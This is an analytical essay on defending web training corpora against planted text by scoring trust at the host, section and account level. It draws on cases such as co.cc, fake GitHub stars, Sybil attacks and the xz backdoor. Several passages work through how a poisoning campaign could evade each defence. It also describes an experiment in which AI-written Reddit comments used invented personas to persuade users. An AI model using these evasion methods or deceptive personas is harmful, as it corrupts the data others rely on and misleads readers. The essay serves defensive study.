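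The simplest defence was to block all eight platforms. When the team tried this on one agent, it used 10.2 addresses per question instead of 12.5. An automated quality score fell only slightly, from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, but the team warns that the score mostly reflects how well the underlying model writes and is not very sensitive to which sources it used. The block also removes honest community expertise and misses any open site that isn't on the list.

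These experiments tested retrieval, not training, so the percentages don't predict how often a trained model would repeat a planted claim. One sentence can be a noticeable part of the few pages an agent reads, but not of a training corpus. The attacks also used only pages on open platforms, with no comparison on obscure sites, so the results can't separate the effect of a platform's reputation from the effect of appearing in the search results.

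### The removal of co.cc

Google showed distrust towards a whole host when it removed all co.cc sites from its search results. The ending co.cc looked like a national one such as co.uk, but a Korean company owned the name and let the public register addresses under it. Single addresses were free, and a batch of 15,000 cost 1,000 dollars, or about seven cents each, according to The Register's *Google dumps all 11+ million .co.cc sites from its results*. The company claimed 11,383,736 registered names and 5,731,278 user accounts, which would have made co.cc larger than .org or .uk.

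Google's *Protecting users from malware hosted on bulk subdomain services* (17 June 2011) reported that the company's scanners had in some cases found more than 50,000 malware domains at a single bulk subdomain provider. It warned that Google might flag a provider's whole domain in severe cases. On 1 July, Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Wipes Out Any Site On CO.CC* (2011) reported that every co.cc site had disappeared from Google's search results.

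Matt Cutts, who led Google's web spam team, said the company reserves the right to act against an entire free host when "a very large fraction" of its sites are spammy or low-quality. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, which tracks fraudulent sites, had independently counted 4,963 phishing attacks on addresses ending in .cc in the second half of 2010, almost twice as many as on any other ending. It attributed the high number to co.cc.

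The company's general manager, James Kim, objected on Google's help forum, and Search Engine Roundtable's *GM Of CO.CC Argue's Google Delisting* (2011) reprinted his post. He wrote that Google had blocked 10 million sites and 200 million pages without notice, although no more than 0.01% of co.cc sites were malicious. He said his company checked new names against a spam blocklist and disabled sites that antivirus firms reported, but had no right to force people to make good web pages. He estimated that 70% to 80% of sites on Google's own Blogspot and on Facebook were neglected, and asked whether Google would remove those too. He added that thousands of Google's users had connected co.cc addresses to Blogger blogs and other Google services.

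Kim's 0.01% covered only malicious sites, but Google's reason for removing co.cc also covered spam and low quality. Kim's figure would be about 1,100 sites. Even if all 50,000 malware domains in Google's June notice had been on co.cc, which Google didn't say, they would have made up only 0.4% of its registered names. Spam and low-quality sites are much more common than malware and harder to define. Neither side gave a public count of them, so outsiders could not tell whether Google's "very large fraction" meant 40% or 95%.

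Owners of legitimate co.cc sites had little say in the removal. In the comments under Google's notice, one person reported losing a university course website and another a personal site. Virus Bulletin's *Google delists all .co.cc domains from its index* (2011) found many legitimate co.cc sites through Yahoo and Bing, which had not removed them, and advised the owners to move to a better free host. The advice was practical, but it meant that people who had done nothing wrong had to move their sites.

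The co.cc sites began to reappear in Google around 20 December. When Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Re-Lists CO.CC Domains After 6 Month Ban* (2011) reported this on 30 December, a search for co.cc returned more than 100 million results. The article does not establish whether Google had reversed its decision or the penalty had expired.

A corpus builder who made the same decision would find it harder to undo. A search engine can restore a site overnight, but restoring the site's pages to a corpus has no effect until someone trains a new model on it. The owners of co.cc sites also noticed the removal because they could no longer find their sites in Google. Authors usually can't tell that their platform is missing from a training corpus, so fewer of them will complain and a mistaken block can last for years.

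### The case for host-level rules

The following year, Google (2012) promised "a strong effort to be granular" and to remove only the spammy pages or sites on a free host, but it kept the option of removing the entire service where spammers had largely taken it over.

Training corpora contain hosts of this kind. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan, 2026) examined the 26.5 million Slovak documents in FineWeb2, a multilingual corpus. An AI agent looked for systematic defects and wrote a simple rule to select each one, and a native speaker then labelled samples without seeing the addresses. The largest defect was a machine-generated content farm on addresses ending in firebaseapp.com and web.app, which belong to a Google hosting service. It had 1,408,437 documents, or 5.32% of the Slovak corpus, and because they were long it supplied 12.3% of the words. The farm had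 passed FineWeb2's filters, and 86.6% of it would have passed stricter thresholds.

The farm was spread across 2,851 hosts, averaging 494 documents each. A builder who scored each host separately would have had to judge all 2,851 correctly, and the operator could have opened more. A rule matching the two hostname endings covers them all. That rule and six others ran over the whole corpus in 0.7 seconds, whereas the team estimated that classifying every document with a language model would cost between $12,000 and $90,000.

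Besides costing less, scoring the whole host gives a result that changes little from one crawl to the next, because it is based on many pages. The corpus builder also doesn't need to keep records on individual people. Blocking a platform gives its operator a reason to remove abuse, and the operator, unlike the corpus builder, can close accounts.

These advantages are strongest when almost nothing on a host is worth keeping, which is only partly true of the Slovak farm. The native speaker judged 14 of 19 labelled documents (74%) defective, compared with 8% in a random sample of the corpus. If the 74% rate held throughout the farm, blocking both endings would also remove about 370,000 acceptable documents. Because the sample is small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 88%. A builder could reduce the loss by using the host rule to choose which documents get a more intensive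 check.

Builders should also read some of the pages before they trust a host rule. In the same audit, the agent proposed that hosts whose names begin with "slo.", which made up about 0.28% of the corpus, were a farm of machine-translated text. The native speaker found one defective document among the 14 labelled, a rate no worse than the random sample's. Blocking these hosts would have removed roughly 74,000 documents, nearly all of them acceptable.

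## Trust given to a section: subreddits, repositories and publications

A single host score for Reddit gives the same rating to a well-moderated houseplant community and one full of peptide advertisements. Scoring each section separately avoids this, and a builder can often identify the section from the page's address alone. A section also usually has more pages than a single account, so a few unusual pages change its average less. How far a builder can trust that average depends on who decides what appears in the section.

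### Grouping pages by path

Web search researchers had to group pages long before corpus builders did. In *Ranking the Web Frontier* (2004), Eiron, McCurley and Tomlin studied a crawl of more than a billion pages and found that spammers had learned to manipulate PageRank. PageRank models a reader who, at each step, follows a link from the current page with probability 0.85 and otherwise jumps to a random page. A page's rank is the share of time this reader spends on it.

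The random jumps give every page a little rank, even if nobody links to it. Spammers collected these small amounts by creating many pages that linked to one target. When the team ranked 100 million pages, 11 of the top 20 were pornographic, and all 11 appeared to have used this trick.

The team proposed DirRank, which ranks directories instead of pages:

1. It cuts each address at the last slash, or at a question mark if one comes earlier. Pages whose addresses match up to the cut form a directory, and each directory is one node in the graph.
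2. It pools the links. If any page in one directory links to any page in another, the graph has a link between the two directories. Links within a directory no longer count.
3. It ranks the directories using the PageRank calculation.

This reduced the billion pages to about 114 million nodes. It also changes what a spammer gains from extra pages. Suppose a spammer puts 1,000 pages in one directory, each with a single link to a target page in another directory, and nobody else links to any of them. Call the rank that a node gets from random jumps one share. Under PageRank, the target gets its own share plus 0.85 of a share from each of the 1,000 pages:

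1 + 0.85 × 1,000 = 851 shares

Under DirRank, the 1,000 pages form one node with one share, so the target's directory gets 1 + 0.85 = 1.85 shares. The team expected grouping to resist manipulation because a random jump gives a group the same rank however many pages it contains.

The evidence for this comes mainly from a coarser version that ranked whole hosts. The team judged 14 of that version's top 100 hosts questionable, which was better than PageRank. They gave no such count for DirRank and had no objective measure of which ranking was best. Spammers were already adapting. One pornography company had 1,442,013 host names under a single .com domain, and the team could see no reason for this except to manipulate host rankings. A spammer can answer DirRank by spreading the 1,000 pages over 1,000 directories, which restores all 851 shares. Grouping therefore protects a ranking only if a new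 group is harder for the spammer to create than a new page.

Eiron and colleagues also thought it made little sense to give every page on some hosts the same rank. Their example was geocities.com, a free host for personal pages.

A corpus builder can use the same grouping without the links by averaging the quality grades of the pages in each group. But cutting addresses at the last slash gives uneven results on today's platforms, as these invented examples show.

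| Address | Group under DirRank's rule | Section a builder would want |
|---|---|---|
| `www.reddit.com/r/houseplants/comments/1abcde/yellow_leaves/` | This one thread | The houseplants community |
| `alice.blogspot.com/2025/03/yellow-leaves.html` | Alice's posts from March 2025 | The whole blog |
| `medium.com/plant-notes/yellow-leaves` | The publication "plant-notes" | The same |
| `github.com/alice/plant-tools/blob/main/src/water.py` | The files in one folder | The repository "plant-tools" |

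Large platforms therefore still need their own rules for reading the path, but DirRank's rule is useful for the many smaller sites that nobody will write rules for.

Caverlee, Srivatsa and Liu's *Countering Web Spam Using Link-Based Analysis* briefly describes SourceRank, which also follows links between groups of pages. SourceRank scores each page by the quality of the source it belongs to, and limits how much rank a hijacked page can pass on. A hijacked page is a reputable page on which a spammer has placed a link. This matters on platforms, where anyone can leave a link in a comment. The paper reports strong resistance to manipulation in tests on over 170 million pages, but gives no measurements.

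### Owners and moderators

A GitHub repository or a one-person Substack newsletter has an owner who controls what goes into it. Outsiders can propose changes to a repository's files, but only the owner, or someone the owner has authorised, can accept them. A repository's past quality is therefore good evidence of the quality of its next file. For most purposes, a section controlled by its owner can be treated like an account.

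Anyone can usually comment on a public repository's discussion pages, so a builder should not apply the files' score to those pages. Control of a repository can also pass to someone whose trustworthiness can't be judged from the project's earlier record. In the case of xz, a compression tool included in many Linux systems, an attacker contributed useful work for about two years, became a maintainer and added a backdoor in early 2024.

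In most subreddits, anyone can post, and volunteer moderators remove what breaks the rules, so a subreddit's mean grade reflects both its posters and its moderators. A high mean may come from moderators removing junk quickly, or only from spammers not having found the community yet. A builder who sees one copy of each page can't tell which. Moderators also have trouble with the posts that matter most here, because an advertisement that reads like a satisfied customer's story may break no visible rule. The moderators of r/biohackers faced this problem.

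Any Reddit account that meets modest age and activity requirements can create a community and become its first moderator, so a campaign can both write the posts and moderate them. Reddit also lets users ask to take over communities whose moderators have become inactive, so a campaign could acquire an old community along with its track record. A builder who scores sections can reduce the risk from newly created communities by giving them no credit, but needs a history of each community's moderators to detect takeovers.

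Medium publications fall in between. Their editors choose which writers to admit, but anyone can start a publication. A builder can infer from a publication's name that somebody selected the stories, but not whether that person selects well.

### Spreading pages across communities

Suppose the campaign on the invented platform puts all 250 of its pages in one average community of 400 pages, and the classifier gives every one of them a zero. The community's mean becomes:

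R = (400 × 0.70 + 250 × 0) / 650 = 280 / 650 ≈ 0.43

This is below the cutoff of 0.60, so the builder drops the community. Host-level scoring missed the same campaign completely. But the campaign can also evade community-level scoring by spreading its pages across communities.

| Communities used | Seeded pages in each | Mean of each community | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 0.43 | Drops all 250 seeded pages and 400 honest ones |
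| 3 | 83 or 84 | 0.58 | Drops all 250 seeded pages and 1,200 honest ones |
| 4 | 62 or 63 | 0.605 | Keeps everything |
| 100 | 2 or 3 | 0.696 | Keeps everything |

An average community can take 66 zero-graded pages before its mean falls below 0.60, so the campaign needs only four communities. Spreading the pages across 100 communities makes them harder for moderators to notice, but the builder's cutoff doesn't require it.

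Even that overstates the protection, because it assumes the classifier scores the seeded pages as worthless. If it scores them 0.44 or higher, as it may well do when the posts are fluent, all 250 can be posted in a single average community without pushing its mean below the cutoff.

Sabotage is also much easier at this level. Getting an average community removed takes 67 zero-graded pages, compared with 333,334 for the whole platform. Seven would be enough for a community with only 40 pages.

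### One site with two verdicts

A section score is most useful when one site covers two publishing operations with different standards. Wikipedia's volunteer editors maintain a list of "perennial sources", publications whose reliability they have debated repeatedly. They rate articles by Forbes staff as generally reliable and articles by Forbes.com contributors as generally unreliable. Contributors are outside writers whose articles Forbes publishes without the checks that staff articles get. The editors make an exception for contributor articles that also appeared in the print magazine.

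A single score for forbes.com will be wrong about either staff articles or contributor articles, and the URL no longer separates the two. Contributor articles used to be the ones under forbes.com/sites, but Forbes later moved staff articles there too, so Wikipedia's editors now tell people to check the byline. A path rule written for the old layout would put both groups in one section without warning. Wikipedia's ratings also come from discussions about what an encyclopedia should cite, which requires a stricter standard than choosing what a model should read.

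Google has had to treat parts of the same site separately because some publishers let partner companies run coupon or product-review pages on their sites, where the pages rank higher than they would elsewhere. Google's *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024) forbids publishing third-party pages to take advantage of a host site's ranking signals, even if the host supervises the work. Pages by freelancers or users don't break the rule unless they are an attempt to exploit the site's ranking.

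Google enforces this policy through "manual actions", penalties that it reports to the site's owner. Its automated systems also look for sections "independent or starkly different" from the rest of a site and rank them as if they were standalone sites. According to Google, a section that loses traffic this way has only stopped benefiting from the main site's reputation and has not broken any rule.

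Search Engine Land named Forbes Advisor, Fortune Recommends, WSJ Buyside and CNN Underscored among the sections whose rankings had fallen sharply. An analyst suspected that Google was testing automated enforcement of the abuse policy, but Google replied that enforcement was still manual. It is more likely that Google was ranking the sections separately. If so, it was already using section-level trust on some of the best-known publishers' sites.

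Publishers objected to the penalties because they rely on income from partner pages. The European Commission opened an investigation, and EUobserver's *EU probes Google for punitive demotions of news rankings* quotes its concern that Google was not treating news publishers fairly. Since 30 August 2026, manual actions under the policy have not affected results for users in the European Economic Area, though the policy still applies elsewhere, Outlook Business reports in *Google Tweaks Search Spam Rules In Europe After EU Antitrust Probe*. Instead of penalising the affected sections, Google can rank them independently, Montti (2026) reports in *Google Updates Site Reputation Abuse Policy*. Rijo (2026) notes in *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30* that a page can now rank in Berlin but be missing from results in Boston.

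A corpus builder can copy the separate ranking more easily than the penalty, because scoring a section on its own pages only requires recognising where the section begins. Penalising abuse requires judging motives and business arrangements, which a builder cannot investigate across millions of sites.

Google says that moving penalised pages to another directory or subdomain of the same site doesn't solve the problem, and that it may treat the move as an attempt to evade the rules. Moving them to a new domain with no reputation is much less likely to cause trouble. A builder who scores by path could likewise check whether a new section contains text from a section that has already scored badly.

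### The subreddits that Dolma left out

*Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) describes an open corpus of three trillion tokens, about 3% of which came from Reddit. The team excluded every post from 26,123 subreddits. It compiled this list by merging several existing lists of subreddits that Reddit had banned and adding any subreddit in which more than 10% of posts were tagged "NSFW", which mostly marks sexual content.

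The list relies on Reddit's decisions about which communities to ban and on users' and moderators' decisions about which posts to tag. These are reasonable judgements about harassment and pornography, but they weren't meant to catch planted text. People running a seeding campaign have no reason to tag their posts, and a community set up to promote a supplement may never do anything that gets it banned.

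The list also goes out of date, because people can replace a banned subreddit with a new one under another name. Dolma's Reddit posts end in March 2023, so a builder who applied the same list to newer posts would miss every community that Reddit has banned since. The posts came from Pushshift, an independent archive. Reddit cut off open access to it later in 2023, so builders of open datasets can't easily repeat the filtering with recent data.

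Dolma also used moderation more directly, dropping posts that moderators had removed, along with short posts and those with fewer than three votes. Dropping moderator-removed posts improves the remaining text in a well-moderated subreddit but makes little difference where nobody moderates. A builder with removal data could therefore also use it to assess each subreddit, by comparing how much obvious spam stays up.

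### GitHub stars as a reputation

GitHub users can "star" a repository to bookmark it or show appreciation, and the number of stars appears on its page. *What's in a GitHub Star?* (Borges and Valente, 2018) surveyed 791 developers, and three out of four said they considered this number before using or contributing to a project. *The Pile* (2021), an 800 GB text collection, also used stars as a proxy for quality, taking code only from repositories with more than 100. It sampled 95 GiB at random from the resulting 630.64 GiB and left further quality filtering for later work.

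Ben Allal, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SantaCoder*, tested whether training only on code from repositories with a minimum number of stars improves a model. They trained models with 1.1 billion parameters on differently filtered versions of a 268 GB set of Python, Java and JavaScript files. One version kept only files from repositories with at least five stars, about 83 GB or 31% of the data. They expected this filter to help, but the model trained on this version was significantly worse at writing code from descriptions. Stricter removal of near-duplicates improved performance.

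The experiment shows that even a low star minimum can cause collateral loss, removing most of a code corpus and leaving a worse model. It doesn't show that popular code is bad. Each model trained on 118 billion tokens in total, so the one with the smaller dataset saw each file about three times as often, and the lack of variety may have hurt it more than the quality of the remaining files helped. The test used ordinary benchmarks, so it didn't measure whether a star minimum keeps out planted code.

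Later work still used star counts. Soldaini and colleagues dropped repositories with few or no stars from Dolma's code, along with files that had too many or too few comments. Adding this group of rules to an earlier set improved performance in their tests, but they tested the rules together, so it's unclear how much stars contributed. Software researchers also use stars, but to find active projects to study rather than to choose training text. *What's Inside a GitHub Repository?* (2026) sampled its 10,000 projects from repositories with at least 100 stars, 100 commits and some activity in 2026. The extra conditions would exclude many abandoned repositories, though a campaign could meet them with a script that makes 100 small commits.

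### Fake stars

GitHub stars are easy to buy. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) found merchants selling them in batches, usually of 50 or 100. The researchers wrote a program, StarScout, to search public records of GitHub activity from July 2019 to December 2024 for two patterns that suggest fake stars.

StarScout looks for two patterns of suspicious starring. The first is an account that stars a single repository, takes at most one other action in that repository on the same day, and never appears again. The second, called "lockstep", is a group of accounts that repeatedly star the same repositories at about the same time. StarScout flags this when it finds at least 50 accounts and 10 repositories where each repository received stars from at least 25 of the accounts within 30 days. A merchant using the same accounts to fill many orders for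 stars would produce this pattern, which is unlikely to arise among unrelated users.

The search found about 6.0 million suspected fake stars on 26,254 repositories. Lockstep accounted for 4.93 million of them. But a repository's owner didn't necessarily buy its suspicious stars, because merchants' accounts also star popular projects to look normal. The team therefore kept only repositories where suspected fakes made up more than 10% of all stars and where at least one month had more than 50 suspected fakes that also made up the majority of that month's new stars. This left 18,617 repositories, about 301,000 accounts and 3.81 million stars.

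The team tested StarScout on a malware campaign that other researchers had already identified, and it found 81% of the campaign's repositories and 76% of its accounts. By January 2025, 90% of the repositories on the final list had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5% of a random sample. This is good evidence that most of the list was suspicious, but weaker evidence about any individual star. The team warns that even if 99% of the flagged repositories had bought stars, about 180 would not have. A builder who used the list as a blocklist would exclude those too.

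Most of the campaigns seem to have promoted malware disguised as pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots. The paper gives no evidence that anyone bought stars to get text into a training corpus, but it shows that a star minimum would do little to stop someone who tried. In July 2024, one in six repositories that gained at least 50 stars had a fake-star campaign. Most repositories with these campaigns were active for less than ten days, so an occasional snapshot of GitHub would miss many of them.

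The star count covers a whole repository, so a campaign could put all 250 of its documents in one repository and buy stars once. To pass a cutoff of more than 100 stars, it would need to buy two or three batches. To pass a cutoff of five, it would need less than the smallest usual batch, and StarScout wouldn't report the purchase because it excludes repositories with fewer than 50 suspected fake stars. Builders who combine a low star minimum with such a check would therefore miss the cheapest way around the minimum.

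He and colleagues suggest that GitHub give more weight to stars from active or authentic users, or from developers who use the software. That would make bought stars less valuable, but GitHub would have to recognise authentic accounts. About 15% of the accounts in the fake-star campaigns also uploaded code and created repositories, and when the team examined a sample of them, they couldn't always tell whether a real person was behind the account.

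## Trust given to an account

An account usually has one author, or a team working together. When a builder scores accounts, a stranger's bad post no longer lowers trust in fern_and_fig's reply about yellow leaves, and a campaign can't benefit from the houseplant community's reputation just by posting there. The campaign has to earn a good reputation of its own, and how hard that is depends on what the builder counts as evidence and how easily the campaign can abandon one account and open another.

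### What an account score can use

A builder can average the classifier's grades for an account's pages, as with any other unit. Accounts also offer evidence that pages and hosts don't.

| Evidence | What it suggests | What faking it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Age | The platform has had time to catch bad behaviour | Waiting, or buying an old account |
| Posting history | The author usually writes acceptable text | Producing enough ordinary posts |
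| Votes and followers | Other people value the posts | Buying them, or running the accounts that give them |
| Few removals | Moderators found little to object to | Posting where moderation is weak, or breaking no visible rule |
| Verified phone number or identity | A real person opened the account | Renting a number, or buying an account that has passed the check |
| Link to a known person | The author has a reputation to lose elsewhere | Impersonating, hiring or hacking that person |

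An account's age is weak evidence of reliability when nobody checks its edits. Zhang and colleagues describe the "Zhemao" hoaxes, in which one editor wrote hundreds of false articles about Russian history for Chinese Wikipedia that went undiscovered for over a decade. If trust scores rose with account age, that editor's score would have increased throughout the hoax.

Votes can be bought cheaply. The Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index, which tracks the market in fake accounts, cites research by a NATO-affiliated centre in which 10 euros bought 10,000 likes or 200 comments. At that rate per like, the three votes that Dolma's builders required of a Reddit post would cost less than a euro cent, although Reddit votes may be priced differently.

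An account's clean removal record partly reflects how hard the platform looks for abuse. In NATO StratCom COE's *Social Media Manipulation 2020* (2020), investigators verified 499 accounts as inauthentic and reported them to five large platforms, and 482 were still active five days later. Platforms may have improved since then. Counting removals also lets a hostile group hurt honest authors by reporting their posts in bulk, in the hope that a moderator or an automatic filter takes some down.

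Identity checks make fake accounts more expensive but don't rule them out. *Account Farmers and Sellers*, by the security company DomainTools, describes a shop offering TikTok accounts that have supposedly passed China's real-name check. The listing shows that sellers advertise such accounts, but not that the accounts work.

A link to a known person is the hardest to fake if it runs in both directions. A botanist's university page might link to her GitHub account, which links back to the page. An impostor could copy her name and photograph but couldn't edit the university's page. But few authors have such a page, and a score that required one would exclude most pseudonymous writers, including fern_and_fig.

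### Buying a good average with ordinary pages

Suppose the builder on the invented platform scores each account by the mean grade of its pages and keeps the cutoff at 0.60. The classifier gives the campaign's seeded pages 0 and its ordinary pages, perhaps harmless advice about watering plants, 0.9. An account then needs two ordinary pages for each seeded one:

(0.9 + 0.9 + 0) / 3 = 0.60

The campaign's 250 seeded pages therefore need 500 ordinary pages to go with them. Splitting the work among more accounts doesn't change the total, as long as each account keeps the same ratio. In general, with a cutoff *c*, seeded pages graded *s* and ordinary pages graded *g*, the number of ordinary pages needed per seeded page is:

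k = (c − s) / (g − c)

| Grade of seeded pages | Grade of ordinary pages | Ordinary pages needed for 250 seeded ones |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 500 |
| 0 | 0.7 | 1,500 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 250 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 84 |
| 0.6 or more | 0.9 | None |

Trust given to an account is the first kind that requires the campaign to write extra pages. At host level it needed none, and at section level it only had to spread its posts over four communities. The 500 pages it now needs are about the lifetime output of 25 average accounts, and a language model can write them in an afternoon. They can be on any subject, because an account has one score across everything it writes about, so good advice on houseplants raises the trust given to bad advice on peptides.

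Scoring accounts does less harm to uninvolved users than scoring communities. A campaign can ruin a small community's score by filling it with rubbish, but it can't post under fern_and_fig's name without taking over the account. When an account falls below the cutoff, its own honest pages are lost, but no other account's are.

The last row of the table is the serious problem. If the classifier can't tell seeded pages from ordinary ones, the account's score never falls, and the campaign needs no ordinary pages. Zhang and colleagues give some reason to expect this failure. They ran three detectors of statistically unusual text on 300 search snippets containing their planted promotions and 300 clean ones of similar length. They measured each detector by the chance that it ranks a random planted snippet as more suspicious than a random clean one, where 0.5 is guesswork, and none reached 0.68.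 The planted text was also more fluent, so a filter that discarded strange-looking text would have removed real users' comments and kept the advertisements. These detectors rely on GPT-2, an old and small model, and a classifier trained on examples of planted text might do better, but the team notes that no collection of such examples exists.

An account score can therefore only reflect deception that was detected some other way, such as through a moderator's removal or an investigation. A builder could distrust everything an account has written after one confirmed deception, instead of averaging that deception with the account's other pages. The campaign's obvious response is to publish one page from each of 250 accounts, so the main defence becomes the difficulty of getting a new account.

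### One party with many names

The term "Sybil attack", for one party running many accounts, comes from Douceur's 2002 paper *The Sybil Attack*, which studied peer-to-peer systems. These systems store copies of a file on several strangers' computers so that no single bad machine can destroy it. The protection fails if one machine using several names receives all the copies.

Douceur considered how a computer can decide which identities to accept when it has only the messages they send. It can rely on a trusted agency, its own tests, or vouching by identities it has already accepted. He proved four results for the case without a trusted agency.

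1. The computer can set a task that uses up a participant's resources, such as a puzzle with a time limit. The task has to be easy enough for the weakest honest participant. An attacker with 50 times that participant's resources can then pass as 50 identities.
2. The computer has to test everyone at the same moment. Otherwise the attacker passes the test under one name, frees the same resources and passes again under the next, without limit.
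3. If an identity counts as genuine once *q* accepted identities vouch for it, an attacker who controls *q* accepted identities can vouch for as many more as it likes.
4. If honest participants run their tests at different times, even an attacker with minimal resources can show different names to different groups of them. With 1,000 honest participants and ten vouchers required, it gets 100 identities accepted.

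*The Sybil Attack* concludes that the attack is always possible without a central authority, except under assumptions that no large system meets. It is a proof about what attackers can do, so it doesn't estimate how often they do it. Some years later, *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* reviewed 90 papers and found no general solution. The most common proposal was still resource testing.

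Douceur's result applies much better to a corpus builder, who sees only names and posts, than to a platform like Reddit, where the operator is a central authority that controls registration and can see devices and network addresses. Signing up is a test of the kind in the second result, because one person can pass it repeatedly on different days. Followers and votes are the kind of vouching described in the third result, so a builder who counts them without knowing who gave them lets fake accounts vouch for one another.

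### Why newcomers pay for cheap names

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) examines the effect of easily replaced names on cooperation. In its model, many players meet in random pairs again and again, and each can cooperate or cheat. Players stay for a limited time, can change their names, and occasionally choose the wrong action by mistake.

If names were permanent, the other players could punish a cheat by treating that name badly from then on. When names are free, the cheat can return as a stranger. Punishment then works only if strangers are treated no better than players with bad records, so established players have to treat all strangers poorly for a while. Friedman and Resnick call this convention paying one's dues. They proved that no other equilibrium, an arrangement that no player would gain by departing from, can support significantly more cooperation.

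Distrust of new accounts falls largely on honest newcomers, because nobody can distinguish them from cheats who return under new accounts. A corpus builder could ignore each account's first ten pages. On the invented platform, the 250 single-use accounts would then have to publish 2,500 ordinary pages in total for their seeded pages to count. But if each of the 100,000 existing accounts has at least ten pages, the rule also discards 1,000,000 pages, half the platform.

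Unlike the players in the model, the builder reads an account's whole history at once, so it can admit the first ten pages after the account has proved itself. The pages that stay excluded are then those of people who write a few and stop, such as a nurse who registers to correct one dangerous answer. Admitting early pages later also carries a risk, since a campaign could put its seeded pages among the first ten and then earn the trust that gets them admitted.

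Friedman and Resnick also discussed charging new users an entry fee. A fee lets people trust newcomers, but it keeps out anyone for whom taking part is worth less than the fee. They also discussed names that are free but can't be replaced. Ford and Strauss (2008) developed a similar idea, blaming the lack of accountability online on disposable identities rather than anonymity. They proposed "pseudonym parties", where people meet in person and each leaves with one pseudonym. A writer could then stay anonymous but couldn't start again under a new name after being caught. Open platforms don't register their users this way, so a corpus builder has to work with disposable names.

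### What a new account costs

The price of getting past a platform's signup checks already acts as a small entry fee. Many platforms text a one-time code to a new user's phone, and sellers with racks of SIM cards receive these codes for customers. In *Mapping the online manipulation economy*, Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2025) introduced the Cambridge index, which tracks the daily price of these verifications in 197 countries and on more than 500 platforms.

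The average price over the year to July 2025 depended heavily on the country of the phone number, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. The last column shows this price multiplied by 250.

| Country | Average price per verification | 250 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | $1,232.50 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $810.00 |
| United States | $0.26 | $65.00 |
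| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $25.00 |
| Russia | $0.08 | $20.00 |

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to photo ID rules. A campaign that wants English-language accounts can avoid those prices by using a British number.

When the team tried to register fake American Facebook accounts, verification succeeded 21% of the time with one large provider and over 90% with another. If sellers also charged the average American price for failed attempts, a working account would cost about $1.24 from the first and less than 30 cents from the second. Most of the difference comes from whether the seller uses real SIM cards or virtual numbers, which platforms have learned to block.

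Price also depends on whether contacts can see the country of an account's phone number. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, the average price rose by 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp, where they can see it. The team found no link between elections and price on Facebook or Instagram, where they can't. A corpus builder can't see the country either, since a crawled page doesn't show it.

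The index covers the asking prices of a few large sellers, and the university's figures don't include Reddit, where an email address is enough to sign up. The prices are for empty accounts on their first day, and they don't show how long an account survives or what one with years of posts would sell for. For a builder who gives new accounts no credit, the relevant cost is that of building up or buying an account with a posting history.

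### Throwaway accounts

Some campaigns don't build up a record for their accounts at all. In *Exposing Secondary Infektion*, Nimmo, Francois and colleagues at Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, traced a Russian operation that ran from January 2014 into early 2020. They found at least 2,500 items in seven languages on more than 300 platforms and forums, including Reddit and Medium, though the operation used blogging forums more. A typical item was a false story supported by a forged document. From late 2016, the operators usually created an account, posted once and abandoned it in under an hour.

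Almost none of the posts attracted measurable attention, and other users often mocked them as the work of Russian trolls. The investigators explain that the operators started with no audience each time they created a new account. A small audience matters less for seeding, because a crawler can collect a page that nobody has read. A builder who gave new accounts no trust would have excluded nearly all of these posts, while one who gave them the platform's average trust would have treated the posts like any others.

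The investigators chose their items partly by looking for short-lived, single-use accounts, so the set may overstate how consistently the operation used such accounts. They included only items they were highly confident about, and expected that platforms had already deleted others. The security company Recorded Future (2021) later identified at least two personas that the operators had reused.

### Accounts with a good record

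Other fake accounts would pass a strict rule. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit community where people invite others to argue against their opinions and award a "delta" to commenters who persuade them. According to *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's own summary, language models wrote 16 candidate replies to each new post, another model chose the best in a knockout tournament, and a researcher checked it before an account posted it. Some replies used a model's guesses about the poster's personal details.

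The accounts commented on 1,061 posts. The team discarded posts that their authors later deleted, leaving 478. On those posts, 9% to 18% of the AI comments earned a delta, depending on the method, compared with 3% of comments by ordinary users. The accounts accumulated more than 10,000 points of comment karma, Reddit's measure of reputation, and the researchers report that no user suggested that AI might have written the comments. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* counts 1,783 comments in total, an average of more than five points each.

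Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the accounts in a Reddit experiment used invented personas, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The accounts were excellent by the usual signs, but karma measured how well readers received the comments, and readers had no means of checking the stories.

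The 10,000 points also came from the accounts that survived Reddit's spam filters. The researchers had opened 34 accounts, and the filters eventually "shadowbanned" 21 of them, which hid their posts from other users, according to a report carried by Administrata. heise online's *Unwanted AI experiment on Reddit* gives a total of 13 accounts, which matches the number left over. After the moderators exposed the experiment, Reddit's chief legal officer wrote in a post quoted by 404 Media that Reddit had banned every account involved. A builder with a live feed could have acted on the ban, but one with a February 2025 copy of the threads would still have the comments and the karma.

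The experiment covered one community, whose members had asked for counterarguments, and human readers screened every comment. The study also never went through normal publication. It is good evidence that AI-written accounts can earn a strong record in a few months, but much weaker evidence about how many would last for years.

The attacker behind the xz backdoor sent patches under the name Jia Tan for years, starting in late 2021. In 2022, other users with little history elsewhere complained on the project's mailing list that its only maintainer was too slow, and pressed him to share control. Investigators suspect that the attacker also ran those accounts. Jia Tan was given shared control and used it to release two compromised versions. Andres Freund, a developer at Microsoft, discovered the backdoor while investigating why logins had become about half a second slower.

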